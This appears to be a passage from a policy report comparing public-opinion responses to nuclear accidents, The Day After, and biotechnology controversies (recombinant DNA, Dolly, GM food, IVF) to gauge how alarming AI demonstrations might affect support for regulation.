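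The alarming article in the *Science Communication* study moved people's views on regulation by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise support for a policy from 60% to about 64%, or from 86% to about 88%. Those figures assume that everyone hears the alarming news. If only half the public did, support would rise by about two points in the first case and one in the second, too little for an ordinary poll to distinguish from chance. So the hack may have persuaded some people even though polls showed no visible jump afterward.

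## What did accidents and films do to opinion on nuclear power?

Pollsters have followed opinion on nuclear power through three major accidents, so their polls can show how long public alarm lasts, while polling on AI is too recent to do so. But most of the nuclear polling questions were about whether people wanted nuclear power at all. Someone can want both more reactors and strict safety rules, so a fall in support for reactors doesn't necessarily mean a rise in support for regulation.

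### A film and an accident twelve days apart

*The China Syndrome* opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the film, a television crew witnesses a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, and the company that owns it tries to cover it up. One character says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down.

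Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months after the accident. The pollster Harris had been asking Americans for years whether they favoured building more nuclear plants. The table shows supporters' lead over opponents.

| Time of poll | Supporters' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after it | 1 |
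| August 1979 | 19 |
| October and November 1979 | opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support for new plants fell sharply, mostly recovered by August, and fell again in late October, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January, supporters' lead over opponents was about half its original size, and opposition had grown by about seven points.

Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because opposition had already been rising in the months before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found for the first time that a clear majority (56% to 35%) opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community. Another pollster repeated the question soon after the accident and got almost the same result. The share of Americans who thought nuclear plants were "not so safe" rose by two points between October and April. The film and the accident both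 came between these polls, so neither seems to have had much effect on these two views.

National polls can't separate the effect of *The China Syndrome* from that of the Three Mile Island accident, which must also have made the film much more famous. If the film had come out in a year without a nuclear accident, its effect would have been easier to measure and probably smaller.

Americans took the accident as a warning, as the research on signal potential would predict. In three early polls, between 50% and 75% of respondents rejected the idea that it was a freak event. But Resources suggests that some people were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

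In the polls, 67% to 75% of Americans approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Only 21% to 26% opposed licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards. This looks a lot like opinion on AI in 2026, when more people wanted to slow development than stop it. However, Resources gives no earlier figures for these questions, so the results don't show that the accident made people want stricter rules.

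### Stricter rules and no new reactors

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for a time. It then required better operator training, changes to control rooms, and emergency plans drawn up with local authorities. Investigators had found that poorly trained operators, faced with confusing instruments, had made the accident worse, so the regulators had good engineering reasons to act regardless of the polls.

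Public opinion may have mattered more for keeping the rules in place than for creating them. *Nuclear reactions* says that trust in the nuclear industry fell to an all-time low after the accident, and argues that this worked against the industry's pressure for looser regulation. If so, public alarm can make existing rules harder to weaken.

Public fear after the accident does not fully explain why utilities stopped building new plants, because the decline had already begun. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, dates the last American order for a reactor to 1978, the year before the accident. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors by then, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs and interest rates were rising. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, point out that utilities ordered no new reactors after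 the accident and cancelled many existing orders. They argue that activists, worried citizens and the media had taken over decisions that experts used to make.

The causes of reactor cancellations after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident are hard to separate. New safety requirements made half-built plants more expensive, so a utility that cancelled a reactor for financial reasons may have been responding indirectly to the accident. The accident could have had this effect even if the public had paid no attention to it.

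American opposition to new nuclear plants kept growing in the early 1980s, with no new accident to explain it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa linked much of this growth to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that dread of one technology can affect people's views of a related one. Similarly, AI weapons could make people more wary of chatbots.

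### Chernobyl and the people under the fallout

In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compiled polls taken just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to nuclear power rose in all 11 countries covered, by 6 points in the United States, 12 in France and about 30 in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia.

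After Chernobyl, opposition generally rose more in countries where people received a higher dose of radiation. The correlation was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later, when a little under half of the extra opposition remained. The comparison covered few countries, and those with more fallout probably also had more news about contaminated food. Still, people everywhere heard about the accident, and those it directly affected changed their minds the most. Most people who see a viral AI demonstration are more like Americans in 1986, who heard about Chernobyl but received almost no fallout.

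Greece had less fallout from Chernobyl than some other countries but one of the largest rises in opposition to nuclear power. Before the accident, as many as 30% of people there had no opinion on it. Hohenemser and Renn think that undecided people who turn against a technology after an accident tend to stay against it, while supporters who waver often go back to supporting it. If this also applies to AI, an alarming demonstration will have a more lasting effect if it happens while many people are still undecided.

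People with firm opinions can interpret the same accident in opposite ways. Poortinga (2014) summarises research by Eiser and colleagues on Chernobyl, in which supporters of nuclear power tended to see the accident as an isolated event or blame conditions specific to that plant. Opponents saw it as proof that the technology was unsafe, and became even more negative. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions of nuclear plant accident risks* concludes that a major accident can make people feel less threatened. This may be partly because Americans could tell themselves that their own reactors were better than Soviet ones.

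The Chernobyl accident changed views on policy as well as on risk. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* reports that the share of British people who wanted more nuclear power fell from 34% in March 1986 to 18% in May. The share who wanted no further stations, or wanted existing ones closed, rose from 53% to 75%. The polls were only two months apart, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain much of the change.

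In West Germany, more than 70% of people favoured banning or at least freezing nuclear power, but only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health. People evidently can want strict limits on a technology without feeling personally in danger. Renn suggests that they were also frustrated by officials' contradictory advice about food and radiation, and directed that frustration at nuclear power itself.

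*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989) surveyed the same Dutch people four times, starting two months before the accident. They were more negative about nuclear power a month after it and less so five months later. But by the end of 1987 they were more negative than in any earlier survey, and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant had kept rising. A follow-up that ended after six months would have suggested that the alarm was fading.

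### Fukushima and what people remember thinking

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to explosions and meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed a survey of 23,331 people in 41 other countries, conducted in the following weeks. Support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell 19 points in Iraq and 14 in China, but only about one in Colombia and not at all in Spain.

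The first figure, 51%, came from asking people after the accident what they had thought before it, which is less reliable than polling them beforehand. In the Dutch study, the change of opinion people reported was only weakly related to their actual change. Latré and colleagues suspect that their survey exaggerates the change, because people had just been asked about the accident and had heard a lot about it in the news.

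Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used polls taken before and after the accident. They agree that people overestimate how much their own opinions changed. Yet in their model of 23 countries, Fukushima lowered support by about nine points among people with an opinion (for example, from 52% to 43%), twice the fall in the survey based on memory. The two studies covered different countries, so the difference doesn't show that people underestimated the change, but it makes a precise figure hard to defend.

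Bauer and colleagues also found that support in the typical country fell about three times as much after Chernobyl as after Three Mile Island, and twice as much as after Fukushima. The polls didn't cover the same set of countries each time, but the ranking is plausible.

It is harder to explain why some countries reacted more strongly than others. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance of nuclear energy*, found that support fell more in countries further from Japan. Latré and colleagues analysed the same survey with a method better suited to people grouped within countries, left out Japan, and found that support fell more in countries closer to it. That result disappeared when they also left out China, South Korea and Vietnam. They found that press freedom and dependence on nuclear power made no clear difference, although both had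 mattered in Kim, Kim and Kim's analysis.

A country's history may be a better guide. In the 11 countries with enough polls, those that had reacted most strongly to Chernobyl usually also reacted most strongly to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84). Bauer and colleagues think that people interpret a distant accident using ideas their country has built up over decades. That would fit Germany's decision to close its reactors, since it had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already planned a phase-out once. People in Finland tended to treat their own technology as different from Japan's. In GlobeScan's 2011 survey of 23 countries, *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows*, Fukushima had little visible effect on opinion in the United Kingdom or the United States.

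### How long support took to recover

After Three Mile Island, support in West Germany, France, the United Kingdom and most of Scandinavia returned to its earlier level within a year. In West Germany it rose above that level, which Renn attributes to the crisis in Iran, presumably because of worries about oil. The recovery after Chernobyl took much longer. In Bauer and colleagues' averages, support grew again from the late 1980s into the 2000s, as governments began to present nuclear power as a way to limit climate change.

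American opinion was slower to turn. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it, according to Rosa. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that general support had fallen by ten points since 1989, to 45%. Over the same decade, half continued to think a serious accident was likely at an American plant. Support can evidently change a good deal even when people think a disaster is no more or less likely than before.

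Support recovered faster after Fukushima. NS Energy describes a later Ipsos poll in which support had risen since April 2011, the month after the accident, in 21 of 24 countries, with Japan, Poland and Spain the exceptions. In the United States, Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* put support at 61% in 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* found that the share of Americans who wanted more nuclear plants had risen from 43% to about 60% in five years.

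People are still much less keen on living near a reactor. Gallup (2026) found that 45% of Americans favoured a nuclear plant in their area in March 2026 and 53% opposed one, compared with 34% and 63% in 2001. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that, three years after Fukushima, Chinese people's fears had partly subsided, but opposition to plants in their own cities was higher than before the accident.

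Support may have recovered more because people wanted electricity than because they forgot the danger. Even in 1979, Resources attributed continuing support for new plants partly to a belief that the country needed them. Bisconti Research (2026) found that Americans who thought energy was a more serious problem were also more favourable to nuclear power. Japan's government has also been responding to the need for electricity. Utilities there had restarted 15 reactors by October 2026, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Reuters' *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand* (2026) reports that the industry ministry wants to rebuild two to five reactors by the 2040s.

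The recovery in these polls is evidence that opposition to a dreaded technology can fade, but none of the polls shows that people now want weaker safety rules. Someone may accept a new reactor precisely because they think regulators will make it safe.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. It is the closest case to a frightening demonstration that involves no accident, though it was fiction and was about weapons, not power stations. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could question people beforehand, which is rarely possible with a viral demonstration.

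Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986, *Before and after the day after*) ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. They found no shift in public opinion against the arms race, though many people had expected the film to cause one. The surveys were only a few hours apart, so other news is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But viewers had also had little time to discuss the destruction they had seen or think about policy.

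In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and questioned the same people again afterwards. Besides policy views, they asked how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that news reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. This fits the idea that a frightening film can affect how people think and feel about a danger without changing which policies they favour.

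One study compared students who had seen the film with 316 who hadn't. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers, oddly, became more favourable to nuclear warfare. Most other studies of the film found nothing similar. Here, as in Schofield and Pavelchak's study, the researchers didn't decide who watched, so viewers may already have differed from non-viewers.

One reason the film had only a small effect on policy views may be that it contained little new information. Americans already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they disagreed about how to prevent one. Viewers who wanted to freeze the number of weapons and viewers who wanted a stronger deterrent could both become more convinced of their position after watching it. An AI safety test can provide new information if it shows people something they didn't know a machine could do.

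The film may have had more influence on President Reagan, who watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and other events that autumn led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him but weaker evidence that it changed his policy, because dangerously tense relations with the Soviet Union that autumn gave him other reasons to reconsider. Still, a demonstration could affect regulation by alarming a few powerful people, and an opinion poll would not detect this.

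### How far AI resembles nuclear power

Public opinion on AI most resembles opinion on nuclear power in its dread and distrust. People can imagine either technology causing a catastrophe that they personally couldn't prevent. After Three Mile Island, majorities consistently accused the plant's owner of hiding the danger. In 2026, about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

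Experts disagree in public about both nuclear power and AI. Cohen and Lichter report that most scientific experts continued to strongly support nuclear power as public opposition grew, but some of the most alarming warnings about AI come from people who build it. After Chernobyl, nearly a third of West Germans trusted both the pro-nuclear and the anti-nuclear side, so they were getting contradictory advice from people they believed. Many people who hear AI experts disagree may be in the same position.

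The biggest difference is in how people use the two technologies. Few people have direct experience of nuclear power, since hardly anyone operates a reactor and the electricity works the same as electricity from a coal plant. But about half of Americans had used AI to research something by March 2026, so they can compare an alarming headline with their own experience. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people less worried. Alarm about AI could therefore fade faster than alarm about nuclear power did. However, people who use AI every day also see its mistakes, and after a serious incident they might have doubts about the system on their own phone.

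Nuclear accidents also happen in particular places. Fallout reached only some countries, and a town can oppose a reactor that the rest of the country supports. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves no contaminated region where people have more reason than others to be angry. The three nuclear accidents were also spread over 32 years, which gave support time to recover between them. AI incidents can follow one another within months, and we can't tell from the nuclear record whether support would recover that quickly.

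## What did biotechnology's public controversies do to support for regulation?

Unlike nuclear power, biotechnology can show what happens to public opinion when a dreaded technology never has a major accident. People argued fiercely about recombinant DNA, cloning and genetically modified (GM) food without any disaster comparable to Chernobyl. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a useful contrast because it also seemed very strange at first but offered something many people badly wanted.

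### Scientists ask for rules on their own work

In the early 1970s, some scientists feared that recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, could accidentally create a deadly germ. In 1973 a group of prominent scientists suggested controls on their own research, a request that Fogelman, writing about biotechnology law, describes as very rare. The next year, leading scientists called for a temporary moratorium. In February 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss how to manage the risk.

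Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes how the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, turned many of the Asilomar principles into rules in June 1976. The rules covered only government-funded research. They came from an expert warning, without an accident or anything frightening for the public to watch.

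But the scientists' caution drew attention to the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berkeley, San Diego and Cambridge, Massachusetts, all tried to regulate the research at their local universities after Asilomar. On the day the NIH issued its rules, the Cambridge city council held a heated, televised meeting about banning the research, including at Harvard and MIT.

The city asked a board of residents to look into the research. According to Cambridge Day, the board's seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience in biology research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and found unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The next month, the city council made almost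 all of the board's recommendations law, with a vote in favor from Alfred Vellucci, the research's best-known opponent on the council.

In Cambridge, public alarm led to modest rules once a few people had time to examine the evidence, and the rules stayed in place after the alarm faded. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* describes research by a historian, Scheffler, who found that nearby towns adopted their own versions and that the biotechnology industry itself began asking for them. Companies presumably preferred clear local rules to the chance of another fight over a ban.

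The federal government relaxed its controls over the following years. According to Xconomy, it did so because laboratories had gained experience and the feared dangers hadn't appeared. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, adds that scientists became less keen on strict controls as they realised how much money the technology could make. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on a change in public opinion.

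### An accident that never came

In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic forecast that an accident could provoke the kind of opposition to DNA technology that nuclear power faced, because people perceived the two technologies similarly in some respects. No comparable accident happened, so the forecast remains untested. A survey from the time does show how much public support the technology had.

In late 1986, a polling firm surveyed 1,273 American adults for the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), which advised the US Congress. *The Future of Biotechnology*, a chapter of the office's report, shows that 77% agreed that the potential danger from genetically altered cells and microbes was so great that strict regulations were necessary. Yet 82% wanted research to continue, and 82% would allow small experiments outdoors. People evidently saw strict rules as a way to have the technology rather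 than stop it.

The 77% figure needs some caution because 55% of respondents in the same survey agreed that people had greatly exaggerated the risks of genetic engineering, so at least 32% agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently agree with both by thinking the risks were exaggerated but still serious. But some people may have agreed with whatever the interviewer read out, as seems to happen in polls about AI.

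Demand for strict rules also didn't guarantee new ones. In the mid-1980s, a White House working group decided that existing laws gave the government enough power to regulate biotechnology. Many people who wanted strict regulation may not have known which laws already applied, and some may have been satisfied with them.

Fear of the technology could be widespread without an accident. In a Harris poll that also asked about the film *Jurassic Park*, in which cloned dinosaurs escape and kill people, Americans said by 57% to 34% that the risks of genetic engineering outweighed the benefits. BioWorld reports that 60% thought genetically engineered organisms were likely to pose a serious threat to human life or the environment. One poll can't show how much the film contributed to these views. But Slovic's forecast at least looks reasonable, since many people already imagined the kind of harm an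 accident would have confirmed.

### Dolly and the fear of human clones

The birth of Dolly the sheep is biotechnology's closest parallel to a viral AI demonstration. Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland cloned her from an adult sheep's cell. They kept her secret until the news leaked in February 1997, about eight months after her birth, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *How Dolly, the first cloned sheep, sparked bioethical debate over ‘creating life’* (2023). She hadn't hurt anyone, and the research had a medical aim.

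Newspapers around the world covered Dolly, the cloned sheep, with the same three or four photographs. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how the coverage moved within a day from a British headline celebrating a world first to phrases like "Hitler's dream". Within three days it was about eugenics and designer babies. *Cloning in the Popular Imagination* compares Dolly to a Rorschach inkblot, in which people see whatever is on their minds. People were reacting to what scientists might do next, as signal potential would predict for something new and poorly understood.

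In a poll that February, 87% of Americans said human cloning would be bad for humanity, and 88% called it morally wrong. CNN/Time's *America* (1997) found that 69% were scared by the possibility. These polls came after the announcement, so they can't show how many people Dolly persuaded. Many would probably have disliked the idea of human clones if asked in 1996.

Politicians responded within weeks. The European Parliament held an emergency debate on 11 March, where support emerged for a Europe-wide ban on human cloning. *International response to Dolly* reports that many other countries, including Malaysia and Japan, banned human cloning or introduced bills to do so. The leaders of eight major countries discussed the issue at their June summit. By 2017, more than 40 countries had formally banned human cloning, but the United States still had not (Pew Research Center, 2017).

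About nine in ten Americans opposed human cloning, but their disagreement about cloning embryos for research may explain the American exception. Carroll's *Americans Oppose Human Cloning* reports that only 58% supported an outright ban in June 1999, and that people divided almost evenly (47% to 48%) on banning medical research into human cloning. In January 2003, Gallup found that 86% wanted it to be illegal to clone a human being who would be born, but 34% would allow human cloning for research.

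Lawmakers had the same disagreement. A file from President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council contains an objection that the administration's proposed ban implied a view on when life begins. Jones and Carroll report in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* that in 2001 the US Senate failed to pass a six-month moratorium on cloning human embryos in the same week that the United Kingdom banned cloning to create live babies. Overwhelming support for a general aim evidently isn't enough to pass a law if people can't agree on what it should cover. A ban on "dangerous" AI could face a similar problem.

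In May 2026, 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, only two points below the figure from February 1997. The share who found it acceptable peaked at 16% in 2018. Acceptance of animal cloning rose to 40% that year but fell to a record low of 27% in 2026. Acceptance of several other practices also reached record lows in 2026, so the drop may have little to do with cloning.

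Some unusual features of human cloning probably helped the bans spread and the opposition last. Nobody was offering the service, so a ban didn't deprive customers or close factories. Much of the opposition was also moral. In the CNN/Time poll, 74% believed human cloning was against God's will, an objection that a good safety record wouldn't have answered.

### Why Europe and America disagreed about the same food

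GM food came closest to fulfilling Slovic's forecast, but the disaster involved beef. British officials insisted for years that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", did not endanger people who ate beef. In 1996 they announced ten human cases of a fatal brain disease that probably came from BSE. Later that year, American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones.

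The European Union (EU) surveyed about 16,000 people in 1999, and Gaskell compared the results with those from 1996. Among people with a clear position on GM food, opponents rose from 39% to 53%. Gaskell counted only people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, and fewer people's answers did so in 1999, which exaggerated the rise. As a share of everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. More people seem to have lost enthusiasm for GM food than became firm opponents of it.

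Even so, dread was common. Eighty-four percent of the opponents agreed that they dreaded the idea of GM food, but so did 31% of the supporters who saw no risk in it.

EU rules became stricter during this period. A 1990 directive had already required a risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism and gave each member country the right to object. In 1997 the EU began requiring labels on GM soy and corn, and from 1999 it effectively stopped approving new GM products. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* in The Wilson Quarterly reports that five of the 15 member countries later opposed rules that would have allowed approvals to restart. Because a few governments could delay a decision, the moratorium could last without majority support in every country.

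The US government treated most GM foods like any others and didn't require labels. In a January 1999 poll, 81% of Americans supported compulsory labelling, but the workshop paper *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* found little sign of growing public pressure for stricter rules. One likely reason is that most people didn't know they were eating GM food, so they had little reason to think about labelling. In August 1999, only 33% knew that supermarkets sold GM food, though around 60% of the food in grocery stores came from GM crops.

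A frightening laboratory result changed this a little. In May 1999, Cornell University researchers reported that a type of GM corn could kill monarch butterfly larvae, and the butterfly quickly became a symbol of the danger. Congress held hearings, and the Environmental Protection Agency asked seed companies to have farmers plant buffer strips of ordinary corn. But the buffers were voluntary, and neither the hearings nor a labelling bill had made labels compulsory by the time of the paper.

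### How much was BSE to blame?

According to the workshop paper, the effect of BSE on European attitudes to GM food is impossible to exaggerate. Experts had wrongly assured people that an industrial method of producing food was safe. France also had a scandal over blood contaminated with HIV, and Belgium had one in 1999 over dioxin in food. In Britain, the share of people strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998.

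But the paper's figures suggest that BSE can't explain the whole difference between Europe and America. The table shows the percentage who saw genetic engineering as a serious health hazard in 1995, before human cases were announced, and the percentage who saw it as a serious risk in food in the late 1990s.

| Country | 1995 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85 | 65 |
| Austria | 60 | 69 |
| Germany | 57 | 50 |
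| United Kingdom | 39 | 39 |
| United States | 21 | 14 |

The questions weren't identical, so small changes mean little. But the gap was already large in 1995. The British also don't stand out in Gaskell's 1999 figures, even though Britain had by far the most cases of BSE. Fifty-three percent of Britons with a clear position were opponents, the same as in the EU as a whole and lower than Austria's 70%. BSE probably made many Europeans warier of GM food, but it doesn't explain why some countries were so much more hostile than others.

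Trade protection is a weaker explanation. Europe grew very few soybeans, so its farmers had little to gain from keeping American ones out, and the restrictions made their animal feed more expensive.

Perceived risk from genetically modified food rose and fell with British newspapers' coverage of "Frankenstein foods", as described earlier. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002), which surveyed people before, during and after the heavy coverage of spring 1999, also found no change in trust in the institutions responsible for protecting the public. BSE may already have damaged that trust, but the result shows that a burst of alarming news doesn't always discredit regulators.

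Attempts at reassurance didn't always work. When British supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients, partly to keep up with competitors, some people in Gaskell's focus groups took it as proof that the ingredients were dangerous. One said, "We’ve been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." When Monsanto, the American company behind many of the seeds, ran an advertising campaign in Britain in 1998, negative opinions rose from 44% to 51%. There was no comparison group, so other news could have caused the rise.

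### IVF was popular almost from the start

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Some critics called the method unnatural, and some doctors doubted whether it could produce a normal baby. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, describes a poll of Americans taken less than two weeks after the birth. Ninety-three percent had heard of the birth, 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. Fifty-three percent said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and couldn't have one otherwise.

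It is therefore not quite accurate to say, as people sometimes do, that the public feared IVF at first and accepted it later. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the first reaction to Brown's birth was wonder and hope, and that some people were rewriting this history in response to opposition to cloning and designer babies. The Center favours limits on such technologies, so it has a reason to resist comparing them to IVF, but the 1978 poll supports its account. The poll's question may have raised support for IVF a little, because it reminded people that the method would let infertile couples have children.

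Familiarity may have increased support from this high starting point. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 14 Australian polls of about a thousand people each. Approval of IVF for infertile married couples was 77% in 1981, fell by eight points the next year and reached 86% in 2001, by which time nearly 2% of Australian babies came from IVF. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that bad publicity about discarded embryos could have caused the 1982 fall.

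In their figures on a more controversial practice, couples donating spare embryos to others, approval among Australians rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993. The undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, while disapproval was 30% in both years. Getting used to the idea seems to have won over undecided people without reducing opposition. The same could happen as people get used to AI by using it.

Acceptance of IVF didn't settle every question about rules, either. In 1979, a US government ethics board held hearings around the country and found IVF research ethically acceptable, and Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that federal funding might follow. About four decades after Brown's birth, The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* reported that the government still wasn't funding such research. Gallup finds that Americans widely accept IVF but are divided over destroying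 the frozen embryos it creates. 49% call this morally acceptable and 43% call it wrong.

### Where the demand for limits lasted

Opposition seems to have lasted where people saw little benefit from the technology. Infertile couples could see exactly what IVF offered them, while European shoppers with full supermarkets saw little reason to want GM food, and hardly anyone wanted a clone. Novelty alone doesn't explain the difference, because all four technologies were new and Americans accepted IVF within days.

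Gaskell's survey is a better test of this than the four histories because it asked the same people about several uses of biotechnology at the same time. Among people with a clear position in 1999, 8% opposed genetic testing for inherited diseases and 13% opposed using GM bacteria to make medicines, compared with 34% for GM crops and 53% for GM food. Nearly half (47%) supported GM medicines despite seeing a risk. People also supported cloning human cells to treat patients but rejected cloning animals, so they weren't objecting to the word "cloning" itself.

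This is still a correlation. People who disliked GM food for some other reason may have rated it as useless because of that dislike, as the affect heuristic would predict. Moral objections and distrust of officials also accompanied the lasting opposition to human cloning and GM food, and the evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

AI could easily follow more than one of these patterns, because the term covers both systems that help doctors and systems that choose military targets. If people judge uses of AI separately, as Europeans did with GM medicines and GM food, an alarming demonstration of one use may create little demand for limits on another.

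As with nuclear power, few of the polls after 1986 measured opinions of rules separately from opinions of the technology itself. Four famous controversies also can't establish a general pattern, because they took place in different countries and decades and differed in much more than dread, novelty and benefit. Including new technologies that nobody argued about might show that many useless or frightening ones never produced any demand for regulation.
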